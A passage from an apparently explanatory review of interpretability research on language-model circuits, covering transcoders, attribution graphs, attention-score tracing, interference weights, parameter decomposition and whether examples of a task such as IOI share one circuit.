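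Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how many steps a computation takes. For an analogy that leads from Copenhagen to Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph collapsed them into features in layer 1. The collapsed graph is easier to understand, but the original model may have used the intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the risk in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this.

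One alternative is to use the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was almost perfectly faithful on subject-verb agreement. They froze attention, normalisation and the neurons' smooth gates to score each neuron, but tested the circuit in the unfrozen model. They pooled the scores from 300 sentence pairs for each sentence type, so the result is evidence about task circuits. It still shows that tracing with frozen gates doesn't require a transcoder or its error terms.

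### What the frozen gates hide

An attribution graph can be accurate and still leave out the main step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. But the difficult part of the task, known as induction, is to find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word after it. This step happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. If the text had also mentioned Uncle Bob, the graph would not explain why the model copied "Sally" rather than "Bob".

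One multiple-choice question asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A model that tended to choose the second option could produce the same edge. Two prompts with matching graphs can therefore involve different computations, if the difference lies in how the model set its attention.

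The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. The suppressed features therefore don't appear in a graph for a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". This method works only if researchers can think of the right comparison.

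Error terms cause a further gap, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own. When Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

### Explaining the attention patterns

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain why a head attends where it does. A head's score for a pair of positions multiplies the vector at the attending position (the query) and the vector at the other position (the key) by the query-key weights. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

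$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j$$

Query feature i has activation aᵢ and direction uᵢ, and key feature j has activation bⱼ and direction vⱼ. The attention score also includes terms for constants and errors. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs, so researchers list the largest first.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge. If two features are many layers apart, there are too many possible routes through heads to list. They therefore switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, which learn features of the residual stream, and trained one at each layer. Every edge then crosses a single layer, so they can calculate how much of it each head carried.

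For the Aunt Sally prompt, earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. The heads that copied the name gave high scores to names in general and especially to those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of these heads, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads took over when only a few stopped attending.

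For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option that carried "correct answer" features, and shifting these features to other options changed the model's answer. Error terms still hid part of how the model identified the correct option.

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, then whether it is red. In both graphs, attention heads carried information from "banana" towards the answer, but one group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums. With frozen attention, we would see two circuits that use different connections. Once we include the query-key weights, a single rule may cover both, in which the comparison between the two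 items determines which heads carry the signal.

The method explains attention scores, but the gate is the proportion the softmax produces from them. A high-scoring word elsewhere can lower that proportion without changing the score being explained. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. In the Aunt Sally case, they also left out the effect of word order. Because sparse autoencoders, unlike transcoders, do not replace the MLP layers, edges that pass through an MLP are not linear, so they may hold only very close to the prompt.

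The number of heads involved is also a practical obstacle. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces this number by training GPT-2 further so that each head attends to fewer positions. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the attention effects took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. However, the simpler explanation describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

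### Tracing one prompt inside the model itself

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, use the model's own attention heads and MLP layers as nodes instead of a replacement model. They look for a small set of edges that reproduces the model's answer to one question. They score the edges into a head's query, key and value inputs separately, so the circuit can include what sets an attention pattern. This loses detail, because an edge between two heads shows that information passed between them but not what the information was about.

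Ordinary faithfulness scores are unstable on single prompts, because they divide by the gap between the model's performance on the real prompt and on a corrupted one, and that gap can be tiny. Wu and Barez use a measure that stays between 0 and 1, called normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{circuit})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{corrupted})}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

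On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04, so it slightly preferred the wrong options. It scored −0.16 on the corrupted version, and the circuit scored 0.10 on the real one. The ordinary measure gives the circuit 2.15, which looks better than perfect. NDF gives it 0, because the circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.14, which is more than the 0.12 gap between the model's scores on the real and corrupted questions.

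Scoring the edges on one question also gives noisy results. Wu and Barez therefore have another model write nine paraphrases of the question, find a circuit for each of the ten wordings, test every circuit on the original question, and keep the best one. They tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges (1.3%) reached an average NDF of 0.6. Circuits found from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges (0.3% of the total) reached an NDF of 0.4 on astronomy questions.

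An NDF of 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds, since random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2 on these questions. Keeping the best of ten circuits also favours lucky ones, but luck can't explain most of the result, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges. Another experiment suggests that the score has practical meaning. Wu and Barez took 32 sentences where GPT-2 small strongly favoured one gender and removed the gender-related features they found in each circuit. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the circuits with the highest NDF and by 0.23 logits for those with the lowest.

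As with activation patching, the result depends on the corrupted prompt. Wu and Barez replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and kept the options, so their circuits contain edges that connect the question to the options. If they had instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers, they would mostly have found edges that match labels.

They also compared seven 500-edge circuits for the IOI task: one from a single sentence, five from other sentences in the same dataset, and one from an average over 1,000 sentences. All seven shared 66 edges, and another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one from the first sentence. In an earlier example, that method had failed to find a faithful circuit for a sentence when run on that sentence, but circuits from other sentences worked well on it. Two per-prompt circuits can therefore differ because the search was noisy,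 even if the model used the same connections on both prompts.

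## Can a circuit for all prompts be read from the weights?

A circuit read directly from the weights would not depend on which prompt a researcher chose to search, because every prompt runs through the same weights. The obvious building block is the virtual weight, the part of the connection between two features that, apart from normalisation, is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it as

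$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

Here d is the decoder vector of the source feature s for layer ℓ, and e is the encoder vector of the target feature t.

Virtual weights leave out every effect that passes through attention heads or other features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already split circuits through MLP layers into input-dependent and input-independent terms. But even the input-independent terms are hard to interpret.

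### Why unrelated features are connected

Models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which is known as superposition. The feature directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so a component that responds to one feature also responds slightly to others.

Suppose a layer has to copy three features that share two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. The virtual weight from each feature to its own copy is 1, and the weight to each of the other two copies is the cosine of 120°, or −0.5. Six of the nine virtual weights are therefore interference weights, which connect different features even though the intended computation does not. They do no harm when only one feature is active, because a ReLU turns the negative signals into zeros. If two features are active at strength 1, each of their copies comes out at 0.5 instead of 1.

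Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. In two networks trained from different random starting points, the intended weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and intended connections between different features. The intended and interference weights in this case overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

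Real models show signs of the same problem. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games connected it to features with no clear link to games. Interference affects attribution graphs less because inactive source features have no edges. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference was a large part of why they turned to attribution graphs, and that interference may be the main obstacle to analysing circuits across all prompts.

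### Weighting connections by use

If two features are never active together, the virtual weight between them can't strengthen or weaken anything that shows up in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

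The averages run over a large sample of text. Suppose the target has an activation of 2 on 100 tokens and is otherwise off. One source has an activation of 5 on 60 of those tokens and a virtual weight of 0.1, which gives a TWERA of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Another has an activation of 5 on only one of those tokens and a virtual weight of 0.8, which gives 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The first source ranks far higher despite its smaller virtual weight. For the games feature, this correction kept a strong connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee and removed many unrelated connections.

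However, the ranking can reflect the text sample more than the weights. Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the correction was doing more than removing interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also criticises TWERA for depending on the dataset. TWERA has this dependence because the product of aₛ and V is the direct part of an edge in an attribution graph, and TWERA is an average of such edges over many prompts. A different collection of prompts could therefore give a different circuit for the same model.

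TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is zero however important the connection is. In the earlier two-unit network, using TWERA would delete the connection through which c switches off h₂, and the output would then be 0 whenever c = 1. In Haiku, it could also delete the connections through which features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Such connections are among the gates that a circuit for all prompts most needs.

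### A readable circuit for addition

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they limited the features to one task and left the virtual weights uncorrected. They gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 of as many as 10 million features were prominent on these problems.

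Most of the remaining connections made sense. Some features respond to one of the numbers, such as a number ending in 6. They feed lookup features, which respond to combinations, such as last digits of 6 and 9. The lookup features feed features for properties of the sum. For example, the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features that promote answers ending in 5. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed one route through this network, and the virtual weights show the others.

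The restriction to sums of inputs also explains why the model needs an intermediate step. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two problems use the same four contributions. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers in a single step. This argument covers every addition problem, whereas a graph of one prompt could only show that a lookup feature was active on that prompt.

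The virtual weights are the same in every context, but the researchers used context to choose which of them to look at. The circuit doesn't include whatever makes the model treat a prompt as addition, and it doesn't explain how attention brings the two numbers to the "=" sign. The cut-off also depends on the set of prompts. Only nine of the 10,000 problems have a sum of 8, so a feature that responded to that sum alone would be left out. Ameisen and colleagues found a static circuit for a stated range of problems, and each problem uses a few of its many possible routes. Outside arithmetic, they mostly found the connections between features hard to understand.

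### A one-layer model written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a model small enough to examine in full, so they did not have to restrict the analysis to one task. The model, a transformer trained at Anthropic, has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits.

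They included the query-key weights, so the description determines the attention patterns instead of taking them as given. With an error term for the transcoder, it reproduces the original model exactly. But it is very large, with about 331 million connections in total. Of these, 21 million are virtual weights that directly connect 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) to 4,096 logits, even though they all pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

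To find the interference among them, Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. If that probability is 0.5, then p(1 − p) is 0.25. If it is 0.0001, then p(1 − p) is about 0.0001, and a weight has to be 50 times as large to be equally effective. A large weight can therefore be ineffective because other paths have already ruled its token out. Helpfulness measures whether the effect improves predictions:

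$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss without } w - \text{loss with } w\big]$$

A positive score means that the model predicts worse without the weight, and a negative one that it predicts better.

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths outweigh it. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case continuations. This is good evidence that interference exists in trained language models, because tokens and logits have known meanings, so badly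 chosen features can't explain the result.

Some large weights are helpful. These include the largest virtual weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text, which pointed to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but the two kinds were mixed in the middle of the range.

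Effectiveness also handles inhibition better than TWERA, because for weights into features it recalculates whether the feature would be active without the weight. For example, one feature is active on line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but position information arriving through attention mostly cancels these. Its most effective inputs include negative weights from spaces and other whitespace. The feature receives about as much input through attention on those tokens as on line breaks, and the negative weights keep it off there.

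### How much can be thrown away?

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. (A nat is a unit of prediction error. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, while guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32.) Performance fell badly when Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, which is roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters.

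The circuit might still be large even if interference could be identified perfectly. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Tens of percent had a statistically clear benefit, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and this estimate ignores the effects of removing many weights at once. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits. They suspect that the computation would look simpler in other units, such as groups of tokens that end words.

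The label "interference" also depends on context. A weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its helpfulness is an average over the training text. A weight that is harmless or useless on average could matter on unusual prompts. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A circuit that omits interference weights might describe the model's behaviour on ordinary text well but be a poor guide to how someone could attack it.

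Researchers can also train a model to have fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) isolates small circuits for individual tasks in models trained with most weights at zero. In announcing the work, leogao describes these circuits as global rather than dependent on the datapoint, although finding them still requires choosing a task first. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights without choosing a behaviour. But sparse training produces a different model, and Turner and colleagues cite work by Drori in which such circuits were small and readable yet unfaithful to the model's computation.

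### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for better units inside an ordinary trained model. Instead of learning features and calculating the weights between them, it splits the model's own weight matrices into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the adversarial version, VPD, at the interpretability company Goodfire and the research programme MATS. They write each matrix as

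$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which responds to one direction, V, and adds its output along another, U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can separate computations in superposition. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small.

A second network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent at each token position, from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged. If it is 1, the subcomponent must be kept. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. It picks some of these numbers at random and uses an optimiser to search for others that together change the output most. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low and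 discourage subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

The search for damaging combinations is meant to rule out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every prompt, marked as important only on that prompt, and reproduce every output perfectly. It would contain no information about how the model works. It fails when unimportant components have to be removable in any combination, because partly switching on the components for other prompts would disrupt the output.

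The same requirement is what could turn per-prompt circuits into a circuit for many prompts. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of subcomponents that matter on prompts x₁ and x₂. If the requirement holds, then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

where f(x | S) is the model's output on x with only the subcomponents in S. Researchers could then keep joining sets without spoiling the explanations they already had.

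### What VPD found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents across the whole dataset, but an average of only 205 (2.1%) at each token position. Allowing more subcomponents didn't increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders tend to split features into narrower ones. This makes VPD's subcomponents better candidates than transcoder features for a fixed set of units.

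Some parts also show how fixed weights produce a context-dependent effect. One subcomponent in an attention layer responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb. It affects attention by pairing with other subcomponents that respond to words like "it" and "there". This pairing is in the weights, so one description covers both the sentences where the subcomponent matters and those where it doesn't.

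The reconstruction is less impressive, because the short description loses a good deal of what the model learned. The model's loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents on, close to the original's 2.71, but rose to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones on. The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". They first found six subcomponents without testing damaging combinations of the others. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586, and also worked for "The lady lost". But when an optimiser searched for damaging combinations by choosing how much of each supposedly unimportant subcomponent to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that withstood this search better needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to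 0.443. Small circuits can therefore pass ordinary ablation tests, and even work on a new prompt, while leaving out most of what the model does to suppress other answers.

For "The prince lost his crown", the larger circuit had 160 subcomponents. It shared 95 of them with the princess circuit at the same token positions, a Jaccard index of 0.44. The shared subcomponents included a path from "lost" to pronoun predictions, while those that carried the information that a princess is female were absent from the prince circuit. Because both circuits draw on the same set of subcomponents, we can see which step changed between the prompts.

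### Do the parts add up to one circuit?

It is not yet clear whether researchers can safely join VPD's circuits. KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because a strong enough search could exploit interference between parts even if that interference never matters in normal use. They don't know how much robustness joining circuits requires.

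The method also assumes that the model's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt that this always holds, because two features in superposition can share a weight. If a model has to double two features and stores them as the positive and negative ends of one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates intended connections from interference when the interference is known. A commenter in the discussion of *Interpreting language model parameters* on the forum LessWrong points out that VPD may also struggle to separate mechanisms that are active on every token.

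VPD gives one set of parts for all prompts, but the full set is not a short description. Each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 9,972 parts in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the matrices they came from. The description becomes short only when a second network selects the few parts that matter at a given position, and that network is a transformer that nobody has explained. The connections between parts are also specific to a prompt, because Bushnaq and colleagues calculated them from the model's gradients on that prompt. A circuit for all prompts would have to describe how the parts interact at the model's nonlinear steps, which they have begun to study.

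## Do all examples of a task use the same circuit?

Researchers usually find a circuit that covers many prompts by choosing one task, such as IOI, and pooling the results from many examples of it. Pooling is harmless if the model handles every example the same way, but the usual procedure doesn't include a test of this.

### What averaging assumes

The usual recipe for a task circuit scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the top-ranked edges. Methods differ mainly in how they get the scores. Edge activation patching ablates one edge at a time. This takes a separate run for each edge, which is feasible for the 32,491 edges that Rai and colleagues count in GPT-2 small, but not for the million or so in a model with 8 billion parameters. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the scores from gradients instead, and a variant called EAP-IG makes the estimates more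 reliable. The averaging step is the same in all of them. With n prompts, the average for edge e is

$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e, x_i)$$

Suppose that 90 of 100 prompts use one mechanism and 10 use another. An edge essential to the rarer mechanism might score 1 on its ten prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.1. An edge with a minor effect of 0.2 on every prompt ranks above it. If the cut-off falls between them, the circuit keeps the minor edge and loses the essential one, and the average faithfulness barely drops because the other 90 prompts are unaffected. If the prompts are instead split evenly, the essential edges of both mechanisms average 0.5 and all of them enter the circuit, so the model doesn't use the full circuit on any prompt.

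Rai and colleagues call this procedure hypothesis-driven, because it relies on an untested hypothesis that all the examples share one mechanism.

### One circuit for two tasks

To find out what happens when the hypothesis is false, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks on purpose. One mixture, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combined additions such as "10 + 50 =" with entity binding, in which the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and then asks about one of them. They found one circuit from 600 additions, one from 600 entity-binding prompts, and one from 300 of each. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges. Its faithfulness on new prompts was:

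| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits are useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model uses the same mechanism to add numbers and look up boxes.

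The edges of the mixed circuit suggest otherwise, because they are mostly a combination of edges from the other two circuits. 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit kept only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it was equally faithful on addition. A circuit with 5% of the model's edges therefore seems to include many that its task doesn't need, which leaves room for a second mechanism. Faithfulness does not reveal this second mechanism because it measures what still works after everything outside the circuit is removed, with no penalty for including parts that only some of the prompts need.

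The effect was common but not universal. With EAP-IG, the mixed circuits for ten combinations of model and task pair all scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) scored −0.47 on IOI, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. With the cruder EAP, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly captured addition.

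### The IOI circuit on changed sentences

Nobody would mix addition with entity binding by accident, so the practical question is whether a single task can also contain several mechanisms. Wang and colleagues had already shown that GPT-2 small makes more errors on IOI sentences that mention both names twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how the circuit itself performs on such sentences. They added "Mary was happy" to repeat the correct name, and then another sentence to repeat it again. These were the logit differences between the correct and the wrong name:

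| Mentions of the correct name | Full model | IOI circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

If the circuit worked by dropping whichever name is repeated, it should fail when both names are repeated. Instead, it did better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. With every path outside the circuit ablated, the second "John" was the only word that still had a path to the duplicate token heads. The circuit couldn't detect that "Mary" was also repeated, so it always suppressed "John", which happened to be correct. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, the same head gave "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". If a transfer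 test had measured only whether the circuit gave the right answer, this would have counted as a success.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new sentences. The circuits for two and three mentions both used the same 26 heads as the original and all 110 of its edges. The circuit for two mentions added 10 edges from the second "Mary", and the circuit for three mentions added those 10 and another 10 from the third. Their Jaccard indices with the original were 0.92 and 0.85, and their faithfulness was about 0.77 and 0.78.

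This looks like one circuit that takes input from more words when the sentence requires it. However, some of the new circuits' overlap with the old one was built in, because the researchers made them by restoring paths to it. They also pooled sentences with different name orders, and the order mattered. When both names occurred twice, the model's logit difference was 2.83 if the correct name came first and 1.20 if it came second. An early head gave about 0.57 of its attention to whichever name came first and 0.27 to the other.

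The IOI circuit fails to match GPT-2 small even on some ordinary IOI sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found these failures by searching for the inputs on which circuits differ most from their models.

### Finding the signals behind each attention decision

To see whether name order changes the computation, we need a separate circuit for each prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called ACC++, which improves on their earlier method, attention-causal communication (ACC). ACC++ looks for the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. It explains the proportions that the softmax produces from a head's scores, whereas Kamath and colleagues' method explains the scores themselves.

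It starts by splitting a head's query-key product into separate channels, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each channel k has a strength σₖ and a pair of directions, uₖ and vₖ. It raises the attention score when the vector at the attending position points along uₖ and the vector at the other position points along vₖ. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. Because each vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the method can calculate each component's contribution to the score through each channel. Each pairing of a component with a channel is a candidate signal.

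The next step estimates how much each candidate affects the proportion of attention on the chosen token. Let cⱼ be the amount that a candidate adds to the score of token j, let pⱼ be that token's proportion, and let s be the chosen token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the candidate's effect for a small change is

$$p_s\Big(c_s - \sum_j p_j\, c_j\Big)$$

A candidate that adds 1 to every token's score has no effect, because the attention-weighted sum subtracted from that 1 is also 1. If "Mary" has half of the attention, a candidate that adds 1 to the score of "Mary" alone has an effect of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. ACC++ adds up these effects as it raises all the scores together from zero to their real values.

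ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works back through the network. At each attention decision, it removes candidate signals in order of their total effect until the proportion of the head's attention on the token drops below a threshold. The removed signals explain why the head attended to that token. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times an equal share of attention. With 14 tokens to attend to, an equal share is about 7%, so the threshold is about 18%.

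The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, and takes 5 to 10 seconds per prompt in GPT-2 small. The average IOI circuit there has 154 edges, compared with 639 for the earlier version of the method. But when a signal comes from an MLP layer, ACC++ does not trace what caused the layer to produce it. The removal test also applies to one attention decision at a time, so it does not measure how much of the model's answer the whole circuit can reproduce. Franco and colleagues found, however, that ablating the signals changed performance on IOI more than ablating random ones.

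They also had a language model describe each signal from passages where it was strong. They then tested whether a judge model matched the description to those passages more often than to random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model. The test is lenient. In GPT-2 small, the judge's median accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

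### Prompts that form families

Franco and colleagues generated 100 IOI sentences for each combination of 15 templates and two name orders, or 3,000 in total. They traced a circuit for every sentence that a model answered correctly, and wrote each circuit as a set of edges labelled with the channels they used. The distance between two circuits was 1 minus their Jaccard index. They then clustered the circuits by repeatedly merging the two closest groups.

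The circuits grouped differently in each of the three models. In GPT-2 small, they split cleanly into two groups by name order, with no clear subdivision by template. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that matched the wording of the templates, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they separated somewhat by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups mixed both name orders and wordings.

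Clustering always produces groups, even when the data contain none, so the groups alone are weak evidence. The match with name order in GPT-2 small is more convincing, because the clustering procedure was not given the name order. The edge sets also left out token positions, so circuits could not differ merely because the names had swapped places.

To compare families, Franco and colleagues represented each one by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its family. This is a real circuit from a single prompt, whereas an average could combine parts that never work together. In GPT-2 small, the two representative circuits shared many signals, but one name mover head received very different signals at the end of the sentence. The cosine similarity between its signals in the two circuits was negative, even though the head copied the correct name in both.

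The descriptions suggest why. One representative came from "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is the second name. Four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover head attended to the word with that mark. The other came from "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer is the first name, so a mark for second items can't identify it. The name mover head relied on more general signals about sentence structure. In both circuits, it also used a signal that marks proper nouns.

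This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two sentences and on automatically written descriptions. A more direct test would be to swap the signals between the two kinds of sentence and check whether the head then attends to the wrong name.

Templates in different families can also have similar circuits. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a template containing "working at the store" with one containing "commuting to the station". The two circuits were very similar, and most heads received matching signals. One difference was a head that was also active on the second "to" in the commuting sentence, perhaps because the model had to distinguish it from the first. These two circuits seem to share a mechanism, with an extra step to handle the repeated word.

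The claims in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* have become more cautious on this question. Some appendix captions still describe "distinct circuit families rather than a single universal IOI circuit", while the main text describes the same clustering as showing that circuits are sensitive to prompt structure. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing keeps the claim that GPT-2-style differences in signals correspond to distinct mechanisms for finding the name, but drops the one about a universal circuit. The preprint title cited by Rai and colleagues called the circuits "highly interpretable", and the later title omits "highly".

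### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through the multilingual model mGPT. The model used mostly the same heads and MLP layers in every language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model therefore seems to use some signals in all four languages and others in only some. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

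Circuits also tended to be more alike when the languages were more closely related. In mGPT, the average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with the difference in their syntax and at 0.88 with their distance in the language family tree. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. These figures cover only six pairs of languages, and four other measures of language difference showed no significant correlation in Gemma. Franco and colleagues call the multilingual results suggestive rather than conclusive.

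### Testing variants of one task against each other

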